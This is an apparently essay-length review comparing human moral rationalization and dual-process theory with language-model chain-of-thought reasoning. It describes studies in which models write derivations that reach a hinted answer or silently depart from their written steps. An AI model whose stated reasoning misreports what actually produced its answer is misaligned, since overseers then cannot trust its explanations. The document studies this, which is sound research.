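# Human Rationalization and Dual-Process Psychology as a Model of Language Model Reasoning

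## What exactly is being compared?

Rationalization is giving reasons for a conclusion or an act that came about in some other way. Psychologists have long described it in people, and some AI researchers now see something like it in large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. For example, a person may hear a story about consensual incest between siblings, condemn it at once, and only then look for reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that seemed to do the same. Given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, it wrote a derivation that ended at 4. In both cases, the reasons read as if they led to the conclusion, but the influence may have run mainly in the other direction.

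How far the likeness goes depends on which part of the model one sets beside which part of the person.

### How a model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the text so far goes through the layers of the network once, in one direction, and the network produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes five hundred forward passes. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model writes. The weights define the model's policy, which is the mapping from any text so far to probabilities for the next token.

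A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Each forward pass takes all the preceding text as input, so the model can write down intermediate results and use them later. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) compare the chain to a notepad that a person uses to work out a sum.

A little notation helps here. Write $q$ for the question, $c$ for a chain of thought and $a$ for the answer. Then

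$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_c P(c \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, c),$$

where the sum runs over all the chains the model might write. $P(c \mid q)$ is the chance that it writes a particular chain, and $P(a \mid q, c)$ is the chance of the answer once that chain is on the page. The same policy supplies both factors, so a disposition toward some answer has two places to act. It can make the answer indifferent to the chain, in which case $P(a \mid q, c)$ hardly changes with $c$ and the reasoning is decoration. Or it can favor chains that lead where it leans. In that case the chain really does produce the answer, and is bent all the same.

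Training shapes the policy in two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next more probable. Much of that text consists of people arguing for what they already believed, so the policy presumably learns that pattern too. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of replies more likely. Models trained this way to reason at length do so without being instructed to, which *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) calls a learned disposition. If the score depends only on the final answer, training favors whatever chains tend to precede good answers, whether or not they describe how the network reached those answers.

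### Intuition and deliberation

The psychological side of the comparison is dual-process theory, a family of views on which people think in two ways, one intuitive and one reflective. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the theory famous, using the names System 1 for fast, intuitive thinking and System 2 for slow, reflective thinking.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, distinguish intuition from deliberation by autonomy and the use of working memory rather than by speed. Intuition, which they call Type 1 processing, is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, without higher-level control. It also makes little demand on working memory, the small store that holds what a person has in mind at the moment. Deliberation, or Type 2 processing, needs working memory to keep suppositions apart from beliefs, so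 that a person can ask what would follow if something were true without coming to believe it. They list speed only as a typical correlate of the distinction, along with whether processing is conscious and whether responses are biased or correct. A person can deliberate quickly and carelessly, and they consider it a fallacy to infer that a process must be Type 1 because it is fast.

They also gave up the "System" labels, which Stanovich himself had introduced, because the labels suggest that the mind has exactly two mechanisms. Type 1 processes include emotional reactions, overlearned habits and much else. In their account, intuition supplies a default answer, which deliberation may or may not replace. Critics have disputed that there are two distinct kinds of process.

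How we define intuition and deliberation matters a lot when we apply the terms to a language model. Speed can't separate the two inside a chain of thought, because a forward pass does roughly the same work whether the token belongs to an immediate answer or the middle of a proof. Autonomy and working memory are at least features we can look for in a model. A forward pass is autonomous in that it runs on whatever text is there, with nothing above it deciding whether it should, and the written text serves as working memory.

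### Two mappings under one name

AI researchers use the System 1 and System 2 vocabulary for two different comparisons, often without saying which.

One comparison, which may be called the whole-answer mapping, equates answering at once with intuition and answering after a written chain of thought with deliberation. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) adopts this mapping but cautions that step-by-step writing may help simply because each small step makes the right answer more probable, an explanation that doesn't depend on any view of human cognition. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) applies the mapping to questions about what other people believe, treating ordinary models as System 1 and reasoning models as System 2.

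The mapping captures a real pattern. Hagendorff and colleagues gave models 150 problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, people tend to say that the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. One version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer in 80% of cases, compared with 55% for people. When told to use algebra, it did so in only 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because much of the written reasoning contained new errors. GPT-4 got 88% right even when forbidden to write any reasoning, and 95% when allowed to. These are old models, but the difference between them suggests that a better-trained model may solve problems immediately that another needs a chain of thought to solve, so an immediate answer is not necessarily careless.

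On the per-token mapping, the forward pass behind every token is the intuition, including every token in the chain of thought. The idea goes back at least to *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which likened a model's token-by-token choices to System 1 and proposed adding a search procedure to keep several lines of reasoning open. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) draws the harsher conclusion that a chain of thought is more output from the same generator, with no separate System 2 to check the steps.

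The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* takes a similar view of human thought, arguing that deliberation consists largely of intuitive steps chained together. To work out 17 × 24, for example, a person may start from 10 × 24. The answer, 240, comes to mind automatically, and working memory holds it while the next automatic step runs. The essay's support is mostly introspection on Kahneman's examples. In an early dual-process account by Evans, reasoning also begins with an unreflective step. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) summarizes it, a heuristic process first selects what a person attends to, and the analytic process then reasons over that selection.

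| In a person | Whole-answer mapping | Per-token mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | An answer with no written reasoning | The forward pass behind every token |
| Deliberation | An answer after a chain of thought | The chain of thought that those passes produce |
| Working memory | The chain of thought | All the text so far |
| What intuition does to deliberation | Competes with it | Produces it, and may steer it |

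Rationalization belongs with the per-token mapping. Suppose a model writes two thousand tokens and reaches the answer someone had hinted at. The whole-answer mapping classifies this as deliberation and explains nothing further, while the per-token mapping lets us ask what led each step toward that answer.

A forward pass may not be one uniform process. In *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, Hu and Franke looked for signs of "deeper" and "shallower" computation within a single pass, with no intermediate steps written out, and found evidence they call suggestive. More importantly, the fact that one policy produces every token doesn't show that the policy leans toward a particular conclusion. One policy also produces every token when a model multiplies two numbers and accepts whatever result it gets. Only experiments on particular models can settle whether the policy leans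 toward one conclusion.

### Three claims

Saying that a person or a model rationalizes can mean three things. The answer-first claim is that the answer comes before the reasoning that seems to support it. The self-knowledge claim is that the reasons given are not reports of the real causes. The steering claim is that a disposition or goal guides the reasoning toward a conclusion that fits it. The trigonometry case suggests all three, so they are easy to confuse, but any one can be true while the others are false.

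Someone who knows 12 × 12 by heart has the answer, 144, before doing any work. If she then multiplies it out to check, and says when asked that she remembered it, her answer came before her reasoning, but the check was real and her report is accurate. To find evidence that a person's answer came first, an experimenter can leave no room for reasoning, by setting a deadline or giving the person a string of digits to remember, and see whether the judgment stays the same. In a model, the most direct evidence would be a probe that could recover the final answer before the chain of thought begins. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal activations. Researchers can also delete or alter steps in the chain and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues point out that a network often has several routes to one result, so another can take over when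 a step disappears, and an unchanged answer does not prove that the step was unused in the original run. A changed answer can mislead too, if the edited chain is text the model would never have written.

The self-knowledge claim can hold even without an early verdict or a motive. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to compute the perimeter without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so they leave out some of the computation that mattered. This could happen even if the model had not computed the perimeter in advance and was not biased toward it.

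In a well-studied puzzle, people see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7 and must pick the ones they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Only about one person in ten correctly picks A and 7. Most pick A alone, or A and 3, the cards the rule names. People who match cards to the rule in this way justify their choice with logic, and Evans and Stanovich know of no participant who gave matching as the reason. Researchers can test people and models the same way, by changing one factor, confirming that it shifts the choices, and checking whether the explanations mention it. For a model, the factor can be a planted hint. If the hint changes the answer and the explanation omits it, that supports the claim that the model is rationalizing. An explanation that mentions the hint is weaker evidence against the claim, because it may still omit other causes.

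Now suppose a juror starts without a verdict but dislikes the defendant. He challenges every defense argument, accepts the prosecution's without challenge, and arrives at "guilty" on the last day. If he admits that his dislike influenced how he read the evidence, the steering claim is true of him and the other two are false. The evidence for steering is a pattern of errors that follows the preference. People with opposite stakes who see the same evidence should err in opposite directions. Researchers can give a model a preference through a hint or training, then search its chain of thought for intermediate values distorted to fit the favored result, or for checks applied only to unfavored results. Reversing the preference should reverse the distortion. In the notation above, the steering claim is about $P(c \mid q)$, so it can be true of a model whose answer depends heavily on its chain of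 thought. A test that shows this dependence therefore does not rule out rationalization.

### Who draws the comparison

In an appendix on parallels with human psychology, Barez and colleagues describe conceptual similarities but do not claim that language models think like humans, and they warn readers against treating the models as if they did. One parallel is confabulation, a sincere but false account of what caused one's own choice (applied to a model, the word means only that the account is false). Another, which they call speculative, comes from patients whose brain hemispheres are disconnected, in whom the speaking left hemisphere makes up reasons for actions that the right one began. The recurring idea is that brains and language models both do many things in parallel but produce a sequential account, which has to leave things out. Barez and colleagues are more reserved about dual-process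 theory, noting that today's models have no clear architectural division between intuitive and logical processing. The appendix reports no experiment, and its parallels bear almost entirely on the self-knowledge claim, since an account can leave out a great deal without favoring any conclusion.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) reverses the comparison, modeling people as if each had a language model in the head, a pattern-completing network that works out what a person like this does in a situation like this. In this model, the same network produces quick judgments through a short chain of thought and deliberation through a long one. Remembering digits would disrupt deliberation because it keeps interrupting the chain. The paper cites an experiment by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla (2007) in which a mental load of this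 kind removed the signs of rationalization from people's moral judgments, but the judgments remained.

The comparison so far uses the whole-answer mapping. The theory's account of political bias uses the per-token mapping, where a norm stored in the network's weights takes over the chain of thought. In a hypothetical example, someone thinking about gun-control figures does a calculation that goes against their side, then finds fault with the calculation and returns to a misleading first impression. The theory also starts from the assumption that people work like language models, so any success it has with human data is evidence about people. Citing it as proof that models rationalize the way people do would be circular.

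## Do people reach moral verdicts before they reason?

In a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the siblings Julie and Mark decide to have sex once while on holiday in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that it was wrong. They bring up birth defects, then remember the contraception. They say the two will be hurt, though the story rules that out. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) used reactions like these to argue for a general theory of moral judgment, against the dominant view in psychology that people weigh harm, rights and fairness before they judge.

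### Haidt's six links

In his social intuitionist model, Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of having weighed evidence or inferred anything. Moral reasoning is conscious, takes effort and proceeds in steps. The model has six links between intuition, judgment and reasoning, some within one person and some between people.

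Suppose a friend tells Anna that Robert treated her badly. Anna feels at once that Robert did wrong (the intuitive judgment link). She then looks for arguments to support that verdict (post-hoc reasoning) and presents them to other people (reasoned persuasion). Haidt thinks such arguments seldom persuade, and that when they do, they work by triggering a new intuition in the listener, not by their logic. In the social persuasion link, Anna's feelings about Robert change simply because her friends condemn him, even if they give no arguments.

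Haidt expects the other two links to operate less often. In reasoned judgment, a person uses logic to override an intuition. Haidt thinks this happens mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare, and that a strong intuition may persist even after she states a different view. In private reflection, thinking about the case triggers a second intuition that competes with the first, as when Anna imagines herself in Robert's place and starts to sympathize.

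In Haidt's model, reasoning can change moral verdicts, but mostly those of other people. Haidt claims that people rarely overturn their own intuitions by reasoning privately, and he compares the private reasoner to a lawyer building a case. Later theories that treat reasoning as a way to produce arguments for others developed this idea much further. Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of his evidence came from research outside morality.

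According to the post-hoc reasoning link, a person reaches a verdict first and then searches only for arguments that support it. This combines the answer-first claim with the steering claim.

### Feelings against harm

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tested whether people condemn acts only when they think someone gets hurt. They gave 360 adults and children of high and low social status in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive acts that had no victim, such as eating one's own dead dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. According to Haidt's later summary, most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they usually still called the acts universally wrong. Whether it would bother them to watch the act predicted their verdicts better than whether they saw harm in it.

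Students at elite universities were an exception, treating the acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Haidt later said that the answers varied much more by social class than by country.

The finding is also a correlation, so it is open to an objection Haidt himself raised against other research. Other researchers had found that people who think life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and had concluded that the belief leads to the verdict. Haidt replied that the verdict could just as well produce the belief. In his own study, likewise, a person may be bothered by an act because she thinks it is wrong.

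To show that the feeling comes first, an experimenter has to change the feeling and see whether the verdict changes. Wheatley and Haidt (2001) told highly hypnotizable people under hypnosis that they would feel a pang of disgust when they read a particular word, either "take" or "often", and then had them judge six mildly disgusting stories. People condemned the acts more strongly when the story contained their word. Later experimenters induced disgust with foul smells, film clips and bitter drinks. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, cites a meta-analysis of more than fifty such studies. The average effect of induced disgust was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and zero after correcting for unpublished null results. This is weak support for disgust as the source of moral verdicts, and it leaves open whether other kinds of intuition come first.

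### The dumbfounding interviews

The best-known evidence for Haidt's model is *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a study that Lund University issued as a departmental report and that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. About thirty undergraduates at the University of Virginia each faced five tasks, which *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes. The researchers expected ordinary reasoning on one of them, the Heinz dilemma, about a man who must steal a drug to save his wife. Two others were the incest story and a story about a woman who eats a piece of a human body already donated to a laboratory. The last two were requests to drink juice into which the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach and to sign a paper selling one's soul for two dollars.

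An interviewer played devil's advocate and argued against whatever reasons the student gave. Björklund and colleagues defined dumbfounding as the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons. As signs of it, they looked for confusion, dropped arguments, bare declarations such as "it's just wrong", and admissions of having no reason. On the incest story, 20% of the students said at the start that the act was OK, and 32% said so at the end. Most still condemned the act even though they couldn't defend their reasons. On the Heinz dilemma, by contrast, the students could defend their judgments.

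In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) point out that the study had no single measure of dumbfounding and that nobody had directly replicated it, although psychologists had cited it for years.

The interviews are also less clear evidence than they seem that verdicts come before reasoning. A student might begin with a reason, hear it refuted and keep her verdict anyway. She would count as dumbfounded even though her reasoning came first. A student who judged by gut feeling and then found a respectable argument would not count. A follow-up that Haidt and Björklund described in 2008 tests the order more directly. Half the participants had to do an attention task during the interview. The task made them more dumbfounded but did not change their verdicts, as one would expect if the verdicts did not depend on the reasoning.

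Dumbfounding is also poor evidence for the self-knowledge claim, because a person who says "I don't know why I think this" hasn't given a false explanation. Any confabulation in these interviews would come from the people who still offer reasons.

### Did the students have reasons after all?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students didn't believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate its details from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. On average, the undergraduates found it believable that the siblings would keep their secret (83), but not that the relationship would go unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer any bad consequences (20).

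Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 more students, much as in the original study. Of these, 21 condemned the act, and none changed their minds after the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. As in Virginia, students gave up most of their reasons, and the average number that a student picked from a printed list dropped from about two to 0.3. Fifteen students endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 said minutes later that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences, so the interview had changed what they were willing to say but had hardly changed their beliefs. When the interviewers pointed out the conflict between their answers, most said they had felt pressured, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

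A third study looked for people who really had no reason for their verdict. It surveyed 53 students in stages, weeks apart. Fourteen believed that the siblings came to no harm and held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the fourteen had nevertheless condemned the act. In interviews, one withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third explained that he had meant only that society disapproves, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

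The other ten of the fourteen had not condemned the act in the first place, while about four in five of the remaining students had. Verdicts correlated with beliefs and principles, as a rationalist would predict. But the causation could again run either way. Royzman and colleagues concede that people may see an act as wrong and infer that it must do harm. Their results are therefore strong evidence that the students had reasons, but much weaker evidence that they had them before reaching a verdict.

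Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, give a reason for condemning Julie and Mark that the devil's advocate never addressed, which is that they risked harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely has likewise done wrong, because he might have killed someone. In a version of the story about first cousins, people who thought harm had been more likely judged the act more severely (a correlation of 0.61 in one sample). Disgust correlated with severity even more strongly, at 0.80, so Stanley and colleagues also ran an experiment. Drawing people's attention to harms that could have happened made their verdicts harsher. The consideration therefore did affect the verdict, though it strengthened an existing condemnation rather than reversing it.

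The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch doubt that the interviewer was asking the right question. In the communities they know in Madagascar, people can't say why incest brings catastrophe either. Astuti and Bloch suggest that people there are thinking less about one couple than about a world in which the rules of kinship no longer hold, and that the American students may have been doing something similar. On this account, the students had a concern behind their verdict, but it didn't fit a debate about whether Julie and Mark got hurt.

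### Standardized tests

McHugh and colleagues measured dumbfounding with a fixed choice instead of an interviewer's impression. In their procedure, people rate an act, read three counterarguments, and then pick one of three statements: there is nothing wrong with it; it's wrong but I can't think of a reason; it's wrong and I can give a valid reason. Only the second answer counts as dumbfounded. In two samples from 2017, 20% and 16% of participants chose it. Also counting written answers that merely declare the act wrong raises the figures to 32% and 24%.

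McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, ran the test outside the West. Participants judged four stories, and 50% of 42 Chinese students gave the dumbfounded answer at least once, as did 49% of 181 Indians and 39% of 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The rates for single stories, which ranged from 9% to 38%, are more informative because each person had four chances to give that answer. Nearly all the participants had ties to universities, so they don't represent their countries.

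For the incest story alone, the estimates depend heavily on what researchers count:

| Study | Participants | What counts as dumbfounded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björklund and colleagues | About 30 students | Not calling the act OK by the end of the interview | 68% |
| Royzman and colleagues, interviews | 28 students | Endorsing "no strong reason", but feeling it is wrong | 54% |
| Royzman and colleagues, surveys | 53 students | Condemning the act with no belief in harm and no principle against it, even after seeing the conflict | 2% |
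| McHugh and colleagues | 42 Chinese students | Choosing "wrong, but I can't think of a reason" | 17% |
| McHugh and colleagues | 181 Indian adults | Choosing "wrong, but I can't think of a reason" | 18% |

McHugh and colleagues think the 2% is too low. By their count, Royzman's method of excluding people who had reasons was wrong in half of cases, while their own method was wrong in fewer than a tenth. Their method still classed 17% to 19% of people as dumbfounded by the incest story. This is a serious reply to Royzman, but the 2023 tests are a weaker one because they didn't ask whether people believed the stories were harmless. A participant who still expected harm, but had just read a counterargument dismissing it, might choose "I can't think of a reason".

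The 2023 results also fit poorly with Haidt's view. If dumbfounding is a sign that a verdict came from gut feeling, it should be more common in the taboo stories. In the Indian sample, it was most common (26%) in a standard philosophers' dilemma about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Neither the Chinese nor the Indian sample showed a reliable difference in dumbfounding between the taboo stories and the ones designed to prompt reasoning.

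### Intuitions that store past reasoning

Even if the verdict comes first, it may rest on reasoning done long before. Cordelia Fine argued in 2006 that an intuition can be earlier reasoning that has become automatic, and McHugh and colleagues cite Pizarro and Bloom's *The intelligence of the moral intuitions* (2003) for a similar point. For example, a woman who gave up meat at twenty, after months of reading and arguing about farming, might recoil from a steak at forty before she has thought anything. Asked why, she repeats the old arguments. An experimenter timing her would correctly find that her verdict came before her reasons that evening, but she didn't make those reasons up, because they are why she has the reaction.

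*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2021) describes how people could reach moral verdicts before they reason. It treats a moral judgment as a categorization like any other, a skill that becomes automatic with practice. Each time a person treats an act as wrong, it becomes easier to do so again. She may start by deliberately applying a rule, or she may learn without ever putting one into words, for instance by changing the subject whenever a colleague begins to gossip.

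People mostly learn about taboos in this wordless way. They hear incest mentioned, feel disgust and change the subject. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults, and did not debate it. Someone who has only encountered the topic this way has a firm verdict but no practice in defending it. McHugh and colleagues expect people to have the same difficulty outside morality, and point to experiments in which people struggled to explain why an imagined creature did or did not count as a cat.

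A fast moral verdict may or may not draw on earlier reasoning, and its speed doesn't show which. The same uncertainty applies to a language model that answers immediately, because its training text contains both worked arguments and verdicts given without argument.

### When reasoning changes the verdict

Haidt thought people rarely reason their way past an intuition. Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene gave reasoning a larger role. In Greene's dual-process model, which Guglielmo reviews, emotional intuition tends to produce verdicts about rights and duties, such as that one must not push the man off the bridge. Slower, controlled thinking tends to produce verdicts that favor the best outcome, such as that one death is better than five. When the two conflict, controlled thinking can override the intuition.

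The evidence comes largely from experiments in which people make moral judgments while doing a second task. In one experiment, the second task slowed verdicts in favor of the best outcome but didn't change the speed or frequency of other verdicts. In another, it made best-outcome verdicts less common. The second task should have neither effect if every verdict is an immediate intuition. The reasoned verdicts were not rare either. In the first experiment, people chose the best outcome 60% of the time, even when that meant harming someone with their own hands.

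These results count against a strong reading of Haidt, but they don't quite show people overturning a first reaction. Someone who takes longer to approve of the push may have rejected it at first, or may have had no verdict until they finished reasoning. An older finding, that people take longer to approve of such acts than to reject them, turned out to depend on a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the act.

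### How often the verdict comes first

Nobody has measured how many everyday moral verdicts come before the reasoning for them. The dumbfounding rates don't estimate this, for the reasons given above, and either side can easily interpret them as support. McHugh and colleagues read the low rates as a sign that people are good at making up justifications. That may be right, but if failing to give a reason counts as evidence of intuition and giving one counts as evidence of rationalization, no answer could count against the theory. The choice of stories also matters. Haidt argued that interviews about hypothetical dilemmas exaggerate the role of reasoning, because the people interviewed have no friends to side with or position to protect. Guglielmo argues that studies of Haidt's model exaggerate the role of intuition, because they use so many disgusting acts.

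The answer-first claim is most plausible for offensive acts without an obvious victim, where people have a strong reaction and little practice in explaining it. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were more often at a loss to justify condemning such an act than a harmful one. They were less often at a loss to justify a judgment of the person's character. Even with harmful acts, some distinctions are hard to explain. In one experiment that Guglielmo reviews, people had to justify patterns in their own verdicts. Only 19% failed to justify treating harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions, while 68% failed to justify a principle about intention. The claim is least plausible where considerations conflict, as when people must weigh one life against five, because a competing task changes how people judge these cases.

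Once people have a verdict, though, argument seldom changes it. None of the students whom Royzman and colleagues argued with changed their minds. Average ratings in the Chinese and Indian samples were the same after three counterarguments as before. In the Middle Eastern sample, ratings shifted for only one of the four stories, about a man who promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week and then breaks the promise, and the shift was half a point on a seven-point scale. This fits Haidt's view of private reasoning, but people who had reasoned well at the start and heard nothing new would also keep their verdicts. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to ask people for a verdict before they have had time to reason, and then ask them again afterward.

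## Does slow thinking change the first answer?

Thompson and colleagues introduced the two-response paradigm in 2011. A person gives the first answer that comes to mind, then sees the problem again and takes as long as she likes before answering a second time. AI researchers run a similar test on language models. They make a model answer before its chain of thought or partway through it, then compare that answer with the one it gives after reasoning to the end.

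### Two answers from one person

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, gave 419 people problems in which a tempting answer conflicts with the correct one. In a base-rate problem, for example, a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a person drawn at random is described as "strong". The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers make an engineer far more likely. In the syllogisms, people judged whether a conclusion follows from two premises. "Roses are flowers" doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water", but people tend to accept it because the conclusion is true.

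Telling people to answer at once doesn't guarantee that they will, so Bago and De Neys ran four versions of the experiment. One relied on instructions alone. Another added a deadline of three seconds, roughly the time other people had needed just to read a problem and click on an answer. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving their first answer, to load their working memory. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots, which people also had to remember while giving their second answer.

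Each pair of answers is wrong-wrong, wrong-right, right-wrong or right-right. The non-correction rate is the share of right final answers that were right from the start:

$$\text{non-correction rate} = \frac{\text{right-right}}{\text{right-right} + \text{wrong-right}}$$

In an invented set of 100 pairs of first and second answers, 40 are wrong-wrong, 20 wrong-right, 4 right-wrong and 36 right-right. Of the 56 pairs that end with a right answer, 36 also began with one, so the rate is 36/56, or 64%. The rate leaves out the wrong-wrong pairs, so it doesn't show how often thinking failed to help. In this example, thinking corrected only 20 of the 60 wrong first answers. The rate should also be compared with a baseline of 40%, the share of first answers that were right, because the rate would equal that share if the second answer had nothing to do with the first.

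The table sets the invented numbers beside the real averages over the four versions.

| First answer, final answer | Invented example | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 40% | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, right | 20% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, wrong | 4% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Right, right | 36% | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| All right first answers (the baseline) | 40% | 33.2% | 45.9% |
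| Non-correction rate | 64% | 74.8% | 87.6% |

Most correct final answers were therefore correct from the start, a far higher share than the baseline would predict. After thinking longer, people corrected only about one in seven of their wrong first answers on the base-rate problems and one in nine on the syllogisms.

Neither the deadline nor the dots reliably lowered the share of right-right pairs. Both should have lowered it if people had been deliberating somewhat before their first answer. Guessing doesn't explain the result either. Each problem had two options, so a guess would be right half the time, but when the description and the numbers pointed to the same group, people were right both times in about 90% of cases. Individuals also tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next. People who changed their answers had been less confident in the first one and took longer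 over the second.

### Are some answers out of intuition's reach?

Many dual-process theories assume that certain answers come only from deliberation, such as five cents in the bat-and-ball problem or the verdict that favors the best outcome in a moral dilemma. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) calls this assumption exclusivity and argues that the evidence doesn't support it. Later two-response studies found the same pattern in other reasoning puzzles, in moral dilemmas and in decisions about sharing money. People who accept after deliberation that one person should die to save five have typically already accepted it in their first answer, given under pressure.

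This seems to clash with the experiments in which a second task made best-outcome verdicts slower or less common. De Neys replies that later studies have often failed to find such effects, and that the effects are small where they exist. In one of the largest studies of reasoning biases, limiting deliberation cut accuracy from 62% to 52%, so people could produce most of the right answers without it.

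De Neys also argues on conceptual grounds that intuition supplies both of the competing answers, and that the conflict between them triggers deliberation. On the usual account, deliberation starts when its answer conflicts with the intuitive one. But if only deliberation can produce the second answer, there is no conflict until deliberation has produced it, so the conflict can't be what starts deliberation. Some theorists propose a low-effort form of deliberation that only monitors for conflict. If this form can produce the second answer, full deliberation is unnecessary, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare with the first answer. Running both processes all the time would avoid the problem, but it would waste effort, and every quick answer would have to wait for the slow one.

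Dewey's commentary, *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, objects that producing an answer is different from choosing it. Both "ten cents" and "five cents" might come to mind unprompted, and a person might still choose five only after checking. The two-response results limit this objection, because people under pressure also had to choose, and many chose correctly. Dewey accepts this and defends a weaker claim, that deliberation is more likely to select some answers than others. A drop from 62% to 52% is compatible with that claim.

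De Neys concedes that no experiment can completely rule out deliberation, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how short a deadline or how heavy a memory load would prevent it. He considers this a weakness of exclusivity, since its defenders can always say that the deadline or load was too mild. But it also makes it harder to infer that a fast answer was intuitive.

An experiment by Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, shows why. They taught people how each of five lights in a row depended on its neighbors, then asked them to predict one light from another, in one condition with a five-second limit. People had never seen distant lights together, so they could beat chance only by working along the row. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability $p$. A light is either on or off, so two errors cancel, and the chance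 of a right answer after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{1 + (1-2p)^n}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, that is 90% for neighboring lights and 70% for lights four steps apart.

Under the time limit, accuracy fell substantially for both distant and neighboring lights, as if people still took every step but made more mistakes at each one. Prystawski and Goodman had expected the limit to ruin predictions about distant lights and barely affect those about neighboring ones. They saw a similar drop in accuracy for both in small language models when they read predictions from the networks' middle layers, before the networks had finished computing each step. The typical hurried person answered in 2.5 seconds, which is within Bago and De Neys's deadline, although these people had no dots to remember. Some first answers may therefore come from quick, careless reasoning.

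### Stopping a model early

A model's written reasoning is easier to interrupt than a person's thinking. The experimenter cuts the chain of thought at some point, adds an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete the answer. Cutting before the first word gives an answer with no written reasoning. The forced answer never enters the model's original chain, so it can't influence the model's final answer. But a person remembers her first answer and may want to stand by it.

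Hagendorff and colleagues made an early version of this comparison, using problems that have tempting wrong answers. GPT-4 got 88% right without written reasoning and 95% with it, so its non-correction rate was between 87% and 93%. GPT-3 got 5% and 28% right, so its rate was at most 18%. The baseline for GPT-4 is 88%, so a model that solved each problem afresh, with no influence from its first answer, could have scored the same. GPT-4's high rate is therefore not strong support for the answer-first claim.

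Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' chains of thought short at several points and inserted mistakes into them. They treated a smaller change in the answer as stronger evidence that the reasoning was post-hoc. They found cases in which larger models' answers did not depend on their chains of thought. The models they tested are now old, but most later work uses some form of their tests.

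Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of the chain of thought. In Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

The title claims more than these figures support. The 32% is an average over very different tasks. The model's answer almost never changed when it only had to pick a software tool, but changed about half the time on multiple-choice questions. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer also changed briefly and then reverted about three times per chain, which doesn't look like a settled decision. Datta and colleagues also tried simple rules for stopping the model once its answer seemed stable. The rules saved about 500 tokens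 per question but lowered accuracy by 2%, so the later reasoning still mattered on some questions.

### Easy and hard questions

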